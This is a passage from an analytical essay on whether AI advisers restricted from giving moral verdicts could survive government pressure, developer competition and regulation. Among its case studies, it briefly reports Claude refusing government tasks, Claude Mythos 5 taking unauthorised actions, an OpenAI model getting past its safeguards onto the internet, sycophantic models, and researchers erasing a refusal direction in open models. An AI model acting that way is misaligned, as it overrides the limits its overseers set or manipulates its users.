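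The difference may be who defines the limit. OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes" and bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. The department therefore mostly agreed to follow rules it already had. OpenAI says the contract holds the department to the current rules even if the government later relaxes them, but nobody has tested this in court.

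Lin's ruling suggests another explanation, that Anthropic's real offence was to argue in public. If she is right, a quieter company might have kept the same restrictions, but if the appeals court is right, the restrictions themselves were unacceptable. Either way, a supplier that refuses to remove a restriction can't make a government keep using the product. Even Lin accepted that the department may buy from whomever it likes.

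The government can leave more easily when the alternatives are good. In April, within weeks of the ban, White House officials were discussing cooperation with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was deploying it. Mythos was useful for finding and fixing security flaws, which apparently mattered more than the quarrel. A restricted adviser that was clearly the best at something might get similar treatment, though only for that task.

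The appeals court also raised an objection that applies less to output restrictions. The majority took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users. In one case, health officials were using the ordinary commercial version, and Lin found no sign that they were unhappy with Anthropic's fix. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly defends the government on the grounds that a commander faces uncertainty when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

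An adviser that always gives figures but never verdicts creates no such uncertainty, because a commander knows before the operation what the adviser will leave out and can plan for someone else to supply it. A state that can't tolerate unpredictable refusals might therefore tolerate a fixed format, though it would still want to choose the format itself.

### When governments ask for restraint

Governments do sometimes ask AI suppliers for restraint. Hegseth rejected suppliers' usage limits in the January strategy, but in the same paragraph he barred models with ideological "tuning" and ordered officials to develop benchmarks for objectivity. Trump had imposed a similar requirement on federal agencies in July 2025, in an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.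 The second principle bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers.

The order is closer to a rule against verdicts than anything in the Anthropic dispute, because it concerns what the model tells people, but it is much weaker than such a rule. It permits such judgements when a user's prompt calls for them, so an official who asks whether future deaths should count in full may still get a yes or a no. It also gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma it forbids, so its definition of neutrality favours one side of a current political dispute. A later president could keep the word "neutrality" but change the example to favour a different side.

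Enforcement depends mainly on contracts and paperwork. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts, get documentation about each model from its supplier, and give users a way to report biased answers. The order allows exceptions for national security systems, where the strategic argument is strongest.

The rule is still evidence that a government can want an adviser that doesn't steer its officials, at least when it distrusts the people who built the adviser. For the same reason, a government that buys its AI from a foreign company, or from one whose politics it dislikes, may think a restricted adviser that gives bare figures is safer than one that argues. That reason disappears if the government can train a model to suit its own preferences.

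Most limits that governments place on their own use of AI concern who decides, not what the AI may say. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a human to make the final decision when the effects on people are serious. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. An official can comply with such rules while approving whatever the AI recommends, so the rules don't prevent an adviser from steering decisions.

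Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the strategic argument. L could hardly be larger here, yet in 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use them, without waiting for Russia or China to do the same. China's president affirmed the principle jointly with the American president in 2024. The three governments probably gave up little, because a machine that could launch by itself would frighten its owners as well as their enemies. They also remained free to take advice from any kind of AI.

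Courts come closer to restricting the advice itself. Since December 2023, official guidance for judges in England and Wales has treated summarising text as a suitable use of AI and recommended against using chatbots for legal analysis. A judge who reasons unaided gives no rival court an advantage, so the strategic argument doesn't apply. But the guidance rests largely on the poor quality of chatbots' legal reasoning, and that reason gets weaker as the models improve. A restriction meant to protect the judge's own judgement would need a different justification.

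### Leaders who consult public chatbots

Restricting an official AI adviser does little if leaders privately consult another one. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether his government should think the opposite. His office said he shared nothing sensitive. Records that *New Scientist* obtained earlier that year showed that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. In October 2025 Major General William Taylor, who commanded the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters he was using a chatbot to improve his decision-making.

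None of these men was evading a restricted adviser, and nobody has shown that a chatbot changed any of their decisions. We know about them only because two volunteered the information and a journalist requested the third's records, so this doesn't show how common the habit is. The cases do suggest what leaders want. Kristersson asked questions that called for argument, which an adviser limited to figures could not supply, and he asked them on a service open to anyone.

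Because such conversations are secret, the strategic argument is harder to answer. Even if two governments installed restricted advisers, neither could be confident that the other's prime minister relied on theirs. Each would therefore have to assign a fairly high value to p in the model above, although a leader's casual questions are less threatening than a general staff's war plans.

### State functions that could keep a restricted adviser

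Military operations, crisis management and private preparation for negotiations are poor candidates for restricted advisers, because a rival with better advice can gain an advantage within days. A defence ministry might well use an adviser that gives only probabilities, but it would want an unrestricted one as well.

Negotiators may nevertheless accept a restricted adviser that both sides share. During the United Nations talks on the law of the sea in the 1970s, delegates disagreed about how much companies should pay to mine the deep seabed. James Sebenius, who worked on the American delegation, recounts in *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (1984) how a computer model built at MIT helped them agree on terms. It estimated a mining project's profits under each proposed set of charges but didn't recommend any of them. Delegates from rich and poor countries came to trust its figures and changed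 their positions in response. But a new US president, Ronald Reagan, refused to sign the finished treaty in 1982, largely because of its rules on seabed mining.

Courts, budget offices and public inquiries into long-term questions are better candidates for a restricted adviser, because a foreign rival gains little from their restraint and people at home have reasons to want an adviser that doesn't take sides. The same is true of an official moral assembly, as long as its government doesn't see the result as a threat to its position abroad. A government that does could let the 100 members keep the restricted adviser and its bare figures, and use an unrestricted adviser to write the case that ministers put to them.

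## Do developers keep restrictions when rivals drop theirs?

On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei a deadline over Anthropic's usage limits, the company published a new safety policy that left out its best-known promise. Within a few days, Anthropic had lost a major customer by refusing to relax two restrictions, and had relaxed another because rivals might not adopt the same restriction. Claude kept the same name throughout, so the episode is mainly a test of whether its developer's restrictions stayed strict.

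### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, the company would either have matching safeguards in place or stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" such models without adequate protection. Version 3.0 removed the commitment to stop but kept the safeguards that Anthropic already had.

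Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results were weak grounds for asking others to act. Governments had shifted their focus from safety to competitiveness. No company could provide some of the safeguards for later models alone, such as security that could withstand the most capable state hackers. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

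Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up its promise to pause because it expected rivals to be careless, before any rival had forced it to choose.

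An appendix now makes Anthropic's promises depend on what its competitors do. The important ones concern "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic is about to have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor near that level can make such an argument and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will try hard to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

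These promises don't cover a close race in which any competitor is careless. Suppose three competitors are about to build a highly capable model at the same time as Anthropic, and only two of them have excellent safeguards. Anthropic has not promised to delay in this situation, which is where its old promise mattered most. It writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but that leaves the decision to the company.

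In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, two researchers at the think tank GovAI, point out that Anthropic's old promise was weaker than most people thought. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and Anthropic did not correct the many people who believed the promise was binding. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals were lax, but now it starts from weaker ones that it will raise if rivals are careful or far behind.

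Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first. They worried that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would cause less alarm than a company halting its work, and that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies would use the change as an excuse. They came to view it more favourably because a company that expects to break a promise has a reason to understate the risk that would trigger it. Their argument is a good defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it doesn't preserve the restriction. If the operator of the assembly's adviser openly announced that the adviser would start giving verdicts, members would be better off than if the operator had made the change quietly, but they would still have lost the restricted adviser.

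### What the companies did without the promise

Anthropic has paused several times since it dropped the promise. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei defended the company's record in October partly by pointing out that it had held Mythos back for four months.

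In the most recent delay, Anthropic put off training its next model until at least January. Amodei announced the decision on 30 November and said that no incident had prompted it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got past its safeguards and onto the internet. Both companies acknowledged that slowing down makes them lose ground to competitors.

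Investors did not seem to object to the pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. The company was under pressure from people it had once counted as allies. Earlier in November, more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab.

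Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that restraint can spread through hiring. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies take much more interest in the practice. This might work for a restricted adviser if talented engineers cared about moral independence as much as they care about safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is less satisfied, arguing in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation requires.

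Rivalry still seems to limit how far a developer will restrict itself when acting alone. Amodei wants a mandatory waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before any company may use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Meanwhile, Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period by itself, less than a quarter of the time he wants for everyone.

The kind of case the new policy was written for has also nearly arisen. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the policy's threshold for automated AI research, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. At that threshold, the company plans to improve its security, keep fuller records of its AI development and submit its findings to outside review. The policy still recommends that all developers make a strong argument that their systems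 are safe, but Anthropic won't promise to do so alone.

### OpenAI's clause

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks, that allows it to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

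The conditions make OpenAI's clause stricter than it first seems, since a careless rival doesn't fully release the company from its obligations. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions. A similar clause for the assembly's adviser might let the operator add arguments to its answers if members were getting arguments elsewhere. Members would at least learn of the change, whereas they might not if the operator loosened the restriction one sentence at a time.

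Clauses of this kind can also lead developers to drop restrictions together. Suppose each of five developers has a 5% chance a year of dropping a restriction for its own reasons. A developer that ignores the others has about a 14% chance of dropping it within three years. If each developer follows the first to drop it, there is about a 54% chance that all five will drop it in that time. Conditions such as OpenAI's reduce this danger only if a company applies them strictly when it is losing customers.

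OpenAI has recently moved in the other direction. Its *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the company's first such rating, which requires stronger safeguards. The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the stricter safeguards to Astra's abilities and to that breach, a security incident involving a site where developers share AI models. The rewrite of the framework could also change the clause on rivals.

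The argument for dropping a restriction when rivals do is weaker for moral advice. If one company takes every precaution against its model helping to build a biological weapon and another takes none, everyone is still in danger. But an adviser that doesn't steer its users protects them whatever other companies sell. Its developer can't say that a rival's decision has made the restriction pointless, though it may well say that keeping it has become expensive.

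### Rules about opinions

Developers already have rules about what their chatbots may say on contested questions. In May 2024, OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It told the assistant not to try to change anyone's mind. In OpenAI's example, a user believes the Earth is flat, and the assistant mentions the scientific consensus but declines to argue.

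In February 2025 OpenAI replaced this with a section on seeking the truth together. The assistant must not pursue its own agenda, and should treat no topic as off limits and describe the main positions on a contested question fairly. OpenAI conceded that the assistant might stay neutral on matters that some people find morally offensive, but argued that the assistant's purpose was to help humanity, not to shape it. The revision allowed discussion of more subjects but kept the rule against steering.

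Anthropic's rules changed more. Its 2023 constitution, a list of principles it used to train Claude, favoured responses least likely to imply that the model had opinions. In January 2026 the company published a much longer constitution that compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. By default, Claude should not volunteer opinions on questions where informed people disagree because their values differ, such as the ethics of abortion. If a user asks for its view, Claude may decline to share it while acknowledging that it has one. Anthropic also warns against false balance where the evidence is clear.

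A model that has a view and withholds it is closer to a restricted adviser than one trained to appear to have no view. But neither company's rule would be enough for the assembly, because these rules mostly govern what the chatbot says unprompted. A member can ask either chatbot for the strongest case against discounting future deaths and get a persuasive essay.

Developers also lose very little by staying politically neutral. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about one in 10,000 asked Claude whom or what to vote for. Telling users how to vote would please few people and might offend half the country, so a developer has a commercial reason to stay neutral even if its rivals don't.

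The incentives are different for personal questions, because a user who asks who was right in a quarrel usually wants an answer and nobody else is there to object to it. OpenAI nevertheless announced a restriction on such answers on 4 August 2025. It wrote that if someone asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, ChatGPT shouldn't give an answer but should ask questions and help them weigh the pros and cons. This is probably the closest any company has come to announcing a rule against moral verdicts for a mass-market chatbot, but the announcement doesn't show how often ChatGPT follows it.

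### What measurements over time have found

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou twice asked GPT-4 the same 1,506 multiple-choice questions from opinion polls. It answered 97.6% of them in March 2023 and 22.1% in June. OpenAI had made the model far more reluctant to give opinions within three months, while competitors were hurrying to release their own chatbots.

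Meta later reported a change in the opposite direction. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said the model refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. It also said the new model gave answers with a strong political lean half as often. If Meta's figures are right, it loosened the restriction on which topics the model would discuss but tightened the one on taking sides, a change that refusal counts alone would not show.

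Anthropic published its own comparison that November. It gave models pairs of requests from opposite political sides and measured whether both got equally good treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 only 66%. Anthropic designed the test and had an interest in the result, though two competitors' models scored higher than its own. Grok scored high even though its developer, xAI, had advertised it as less restricted than its rivals. But the test doesn't measure whether models withhold verdicts, since a model could score 100% by writing equally forceful propaganda for both sides.

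Independent monitoring has only recently begun. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Yunlang Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repeatedly tests models on more than 400 social issues and records when they refuse. The system tracked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and could detect policy changes that the companies had not announced. An assembly could run similar tests on its official adviser every week, using questions designed to elicit a verdict, to catch gradual loosening that no single member was likely to notice.

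Developers have made models more willing to discuss contested subjects, but most still discourage them from taking sides unprompted. None of these measurements shows a steady move towards open advocacy.

### Two changes that users reversed

Restrictions have been less stable when they removed something users had become attached to. Many users of Replika, an AI companion app, had romantic or sexual conversations with their companions. In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the app's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and the lack of any real age check. At about the same time, Luka blocked erotic conversation for everyone.

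Users described the change as losing a partner, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. Reuters reported that the app had about 2 million users, of whom 250,000 paid. In late March, roughly seven weeks after the restriction began, Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, let users who had joined before 1 February, but not newer ones, go back to the earlier version. Luka released a separate app for romance later that year.

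Luka therefore lifted the restriction only for users who had known the unrestricted version. An assembly could restrict its adviser from the first day, so that members would never have received a verdict from it and would have no old version to demand back. They could still ask an unrestricted AI on their phones.

The second reversal was about a model's manner. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, a warmer and more flattering model, from ChatGPT's menu. OpenAI reported that in tests designed to provoke sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% with GPT-5. Many users hated the change. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back. A week later the company made GPT-5 itself friendlier, with phrases such as "Good question", but said that sycophancy had not increased.

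OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Users protested again, but this time the company didn't reverse its decision. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. It had also added settings to newer models that let people make them warmer and more enthusiastic. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits had blamed GPT-4o for suicides and delusions, which gave OpenAI another reason to retire it, though the company cited low use and better replacements.

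GPT-4o and GPT-5 were not an unrestricted and a restricted moral adviser, since both could give opinions. The case is still useful because OpenAI tried to remove something that many people enjoyed and that was arguably bad for their judgement. It succeeded only after most users had stopped using GPT-4o and the rest could recreate part of what they missed. The retirement therefore succeeded partly because OpenAI had loosened its newer models.

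### Why Character.AI's restriction tightened

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, and its younger users valued those conversations highly. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, starting with a limit of two hours a day. It offered teenagers other features instead, including more structured interactive stories. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, expected some of them to leave. The company acted without waiting for its competitors, while rival apps and general chatbots remained available.

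Character.AI had strong reasons to act before its rivals. Megan Garcia had sued the company in 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, and other families later sued too. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Character.AI and six other companies about how their chatbots affect children. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October, and the day before Character.AI's announcement, two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The company acknowledged that questions from regulators had influenced its decision.

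The company could also afford the restriction, because under-18s made up less than 10% of its users, by its own account, and adults could carry on as before. Replika had faced a regulator too, but its restriction applied to paying adults, while the regulator was mainly concerned about children. Replika's developer, Luka, could therefore give its older customers what they wanted without openly defying the regulator.

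Reputation seems to have played a part in all of these cases, sometimes favoring restrictions and sometimes discouraging them. Replika and OpenAI looked cruel when they took something away from devoted users, whereas Character.AI looked reckless for as long as it did nothing. Whether a restriction lasts therefore depends less on competition than on who gets hurt if the company drops it, and whether those people can make the company face consequences.

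The assembly's adviser would be in a weak position by that standard. Nobody dies when a chatbot talks a member out of discounting, and if Teng and colleagues are right about how little people notice, the member may never know it happened. The operator would hear every week from members who wanted fuller answers, but complaints about too much steering would probably come only from a faction that disliked the direction.

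## Could the law require restricted advice on moral questions?

An operator under pressure to give fuller answers might resist longer if the law forbade such answers. Whether the law could work depends a good deal on its wording, which is harder to settle than it looks.

### Two draft rules

A rule for the assembly might read: "While a question is before the assembly, no member may consult an AI system that states or implies how the assembly should answer it." A rule for everyone might read: "No one may offer the public an AI system that gives moral advice."

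The word "implies" makes the assembly's rule too broad, but removing it would leave a loophole. Suppose a member asks the official adviser how governments discount the distant future. It replies that since 2003 the British Treasury has told officials to lower their discount rate in steps, from 3.5% a year to 1% for effects more than 300 years away. This is public information, but it also suggests that high rates are hard to defend over long periods. If the adviser had instead mentioned that American agencies have long used rates of 3% and 7%, its answer would have suggested the opposite. Read strictly, the rule forbids both answers, along with most other facts worth reporting. Without the word "implies", though, the adviser could tell members that most philosophers who write on the subject reject discounting people merely for living later, as long as it didn't state a conclusion of its own.

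The assembly could instead regulate who chooses the facts. It might require the official adviser to run only the calculations that at least ten members have requested, and to send every result to all 100. The adviser would then have no choice over which facts members receive, and an inspector could check compliance by comparing the requests with the results. But the adviser could no longer warn members about something none of them had thought to ask about.

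A worse problem with the public rule is that moral advice has no clear boundary. A nurse asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague who came to work drunk. A man asks whether to move his father into a care home, and a manager asks which two of her staff to dismiss. These questions are partly moral, but also legal, medical or commercial. A broad definition would cover much of what people ask chatbots about their own lives. If the rule covered only statements that something is right or wrong, it would be easy to avoid, because the chatbot could still influence the man by telling him that most people in his position later feel relieved.

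### How existing laws limit what software may say

Legislators who restrict AI advice have mostly avoided defining a forbidden opinion. They define the setting, the user or the harm instead.

American law favours clinical software that presents its output in a certain form, but does not ban other forms. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, lists four conditions for the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information such as records and guidelines, and must support a health professional's decision without directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely mainly on the software. A company can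 still sell software that fails a condition, but must meet the requirements for a device, which can include getting the FDA's clearance before selling it.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the last condition by describing in plain language how the software works, what data it uses and how well it performed in tests. The software should also point out anything missing from the patient's information. Software for urgent decisions cannot qualify, because a doctor has no time to review its reasoning and people rely more on machines under pressure. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack may therefore be exempt from device regulation, but one that estimates the risk over the next 24 hours is not. An assembly could copy the exclusion of urgent decisions fairly easily, for example by closing its official adviser to new questions on the day of a vote.

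The FDA once came closer to prohibiting software from giving a single answer. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, software exempt from the FDA's device requirements could previously offer only a list of recommendations. The FDA published that stricter reading in 2022, and it lasted a little over three years. Since January 2026, the FDA has chosen not to enforce the requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The written condition still excludes a specific "output or directive", so the FDA has clearly loosened the restriction, even though it had no competitor.

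The exemption seems to have little effect on general chatbots. In 2025 Gary Weissman and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 the FDA's criteria and described medical cases to them. In the emergency cases, both models often recommended a specific diagnosis or treatment anyway. Software that advises patients directly falls outside the exemption, but the law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the new guidance still concentrates on tools for professionals.

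Illinois went further and banned AI from conducting therapy. The *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which the governor signed in August 2025, prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for scheduling, billing, keeping records and drafting treatment plans that she then reviews, but not for holding therapeutic conversations with clients or detecting their emotions. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

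The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, so it does not restrict the clergy and fellow sufferers to whom people often take moral questions. Because of the last exemption, whether the Act covers a product also depends a good deal on how the company describes it. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that one therapy app, Ash, had stopped accepting users in Illinois, while another, Earkick, had changed its description from an "empathetic AI counselor" to a "chatbot for self care". ChatGPT, which many people use for the same purpose but which OpenAI does not market as therapy, stayed available. A law against "AI moral advisers" could similarly drive out products marketed as giving moral advice and leave in place the general chatbots that give most of it.

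The European Union's AI Act looks more promising because it directly addresses steering. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban has applied since February 2025, and national authorities can fine a company that breaks it up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a system breaks the rule only if it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

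Few moral advisers would meet all of those conditions. The covert persuasion in Teng and colleagues' experiment might count as deceptive, but it shifted people's ratings only slightly, and a regulator would struggle to identify anyone it had significantly harmed. A member who changes her mind about discounting after hearing an honest but one-sided argument has an even weaker complaint. There is little evidence yet of how the ban has affected ordinary chatbots, and a company can reasonably argue that its product persuades people without manipulating them.

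China's rules come closest to naming the behaviour that worries supporters of restricted advisers. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companies that offer human-like AI may not cater excessively to users, make them emotionally dependent, or manipulate them emotionally into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. They must remind users every two hours how long they have been talking, and must file a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered users. The Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies issued the rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026. Fines are capped at about $30,000, but the agencies can also shut a service down.

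The rules cover only services that provide continuing emotional interaction. When officials published a draft at the end of 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that it might apply to companion apps alone or to virtually all chatbots. The final version excludes question-and-answer services, work assistants and educational tools that do not offer such interaction. The adviser on the assembly member's phone would probably be excluded, even if it mentioned her grandchildren. The rules are also too recent for anyone to have measured their effect.

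### What happened when Italy cut off ChatGPT

Italy took a popular general-purpose adviser away from everyone for four weeks in 2023, which none of these laws does. On 31 March the data protection authority that had acted against Replika ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked Italian users and restored access on 28 April after making changes to satisfy the authority. Economists have used the episode to estimate how much people lose without a chatbot and how readily they get round a ban. All of them studied programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, because it keeps a public record of their work.

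The best-known figure comes from a paper that its authors have since replaced. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed about 8,000 programmers and reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% in the first two working days. Output here meant releases, the finished versions of software that programmers publish. Only about 2.4% of these programmers published one on a given day, and the fall appeared only among those who had listed an organisation on their profile. Their other activity did not fall significantly.

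In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky enlarged the sample to more than 36,000 people and compared four working days before the ban with four after it. They no longer found a significant effect on overall output. Less experienced programmers did slightly more and better work without ChatGPT, perhaps because they had been losing time to its mistakes. Experienced programmers resolved fewer reported problems.

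*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and reached a different conclusion. Italians' output fell by 6.4% during the ban, and output among the newest quarter of users fell by about 15%. Users with moderate experience took up new programming languages about 15% less often. The two studies may disagree about beginners because they differ in length. Someone who stops using a poor tool might work faster for a few days and still miss it after three weeks. The studies also used different cutoffs for who counted as a beginner.

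Many Italians looked for a way round the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky tracked Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. Google's index of these searches was 52 percentage points higher on the first working day than they estimated it would have been without the ban, and it averaged 21 points higher over the week. The index measures searches relative to other searches in the same country, so it doesn't show how many Italians wanted a VPN. Use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9%, while use of Tor's ordinary entry points hardly changed.

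Nobody knows how many of these people got back into ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues argue that circumvention did not distort their results much, because they found similar losses in the first week alone, before many people would have adopted VPNs. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that searches jumped on the first working day, which weakens that check. But if Bonabi and colleagues are right that output fell for the whole month, a fair number of programmers must have gone without ChatGPT even though guides to evading the ban were easy to find, which suggests that a small obstacle stops some people.

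This is mildly encouraging for an assembly, because many members would probably obey a ban that they could evade in ten minutes. But the members most determined to win would have the strongest reason to evade it. The Italian authority also took away the whole product, whereas a rule against verdicts would leave people with a useful adviser and less reason to look for another.

### Why downloadable models make a general ban leak

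Italy's ban was easy to impose because one company controlled access to ChatGPT, and Italians had few good substitutes. Anthropic, for example, did not launch Claude in Europe until May 2024. A government that wanted to ban moral advice now would face dozens of suppliers and, more seriously, models that no supplier controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model and then run it on their own computer without an internet connection. Blocking websites has no effect once they have it, and no company has a record of the conversation. If the developer later adds a restriction, the copies people have already downloaded don't change.

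Users can also remove restrictions that the developer built in. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open chat models and found that refusals in each depended largely on a single direction in the model's internal activity, which they could find and erase. The altered models answered requests they had refused before, with little loss of other abilities. If a law required every developer to train models not to give moral verdicts, the restriction would therefore remain mainly for users who were content with it.

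The best open models are some months behind the leading commercial ones, which matters a great deal for hard research. For moral advice, however, they are close substitutes, because even a model from last year can write a persuasive essay on future generations. Most people will not bother to install an open model, but a company abroad can offer them one through a website.

A rule that covers only official proceedings would be much easier to enforce, because the assembly's staff would need to supervise only 100 people in one building. They can collect phones at the door, provide computers that connect only to the official adviser, and require members to say where an argument came from when they put it on the record. They can also exclude a member who breaks the rule. But they cannot stop her from consulting a downloaded model at home. The rule would stop members from asking a chatbot for a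 rebuttal in the middle of a debate and would probably make most of them more careful at home, but some unrestricted advice would still reach the assembly.

### The censorship objection

Even a rule that worked perfectly might be wrong. It would stop people from hearing a machine's answers to moral questions, and governments have often claimed to be protecting citizens' judgement when they were protecting themselves.

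American courts have not decided whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over the death of Megan Garcia's son. But she allowed Character.AI to assert its users' right to receive the output, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. *The Listener's First Amendment* argues that this right should be enough to make courts examine a restriction closely, whether or not the machine counts as a speaker, but concedes that the principle could cover every product that produces words. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warns that if chatbot output had no protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise it.

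If courts do protect the output, much will depend on *Chiles v. Salazar*, which the Supreme Court decided on 31 March 2026. Colorado had barred licensed counsellors from using talk therapy to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, while letting them support a minor who was changing gender. The court ruled eight to one for a counsellor who objected. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion treated her conversations as speech even though Colorado called them treatment. He found that the law favoured one viewpoint and so had to pass the strictest constitutional test. He wrote that any effort to "enforce orthodoxy in thought or speech" conflicts with the First Amendment. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented on the ground that states may regulate medical care.

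A rule against moral verdicts differs from Colorado's law because it would restrict both sides. An adviser could say neither that future deaths should count in full nor that they should count for less. Justice Elena Kagan, who joined the majority, wrote separately that a law restricting a subject without favouring a viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question", as SCOTUSblog reports. The public rule might therefore have some chance in court, though probably a poor one. It would cover an enormous range of conversation, and the government would have to show why a narrower rule wouldn't work.

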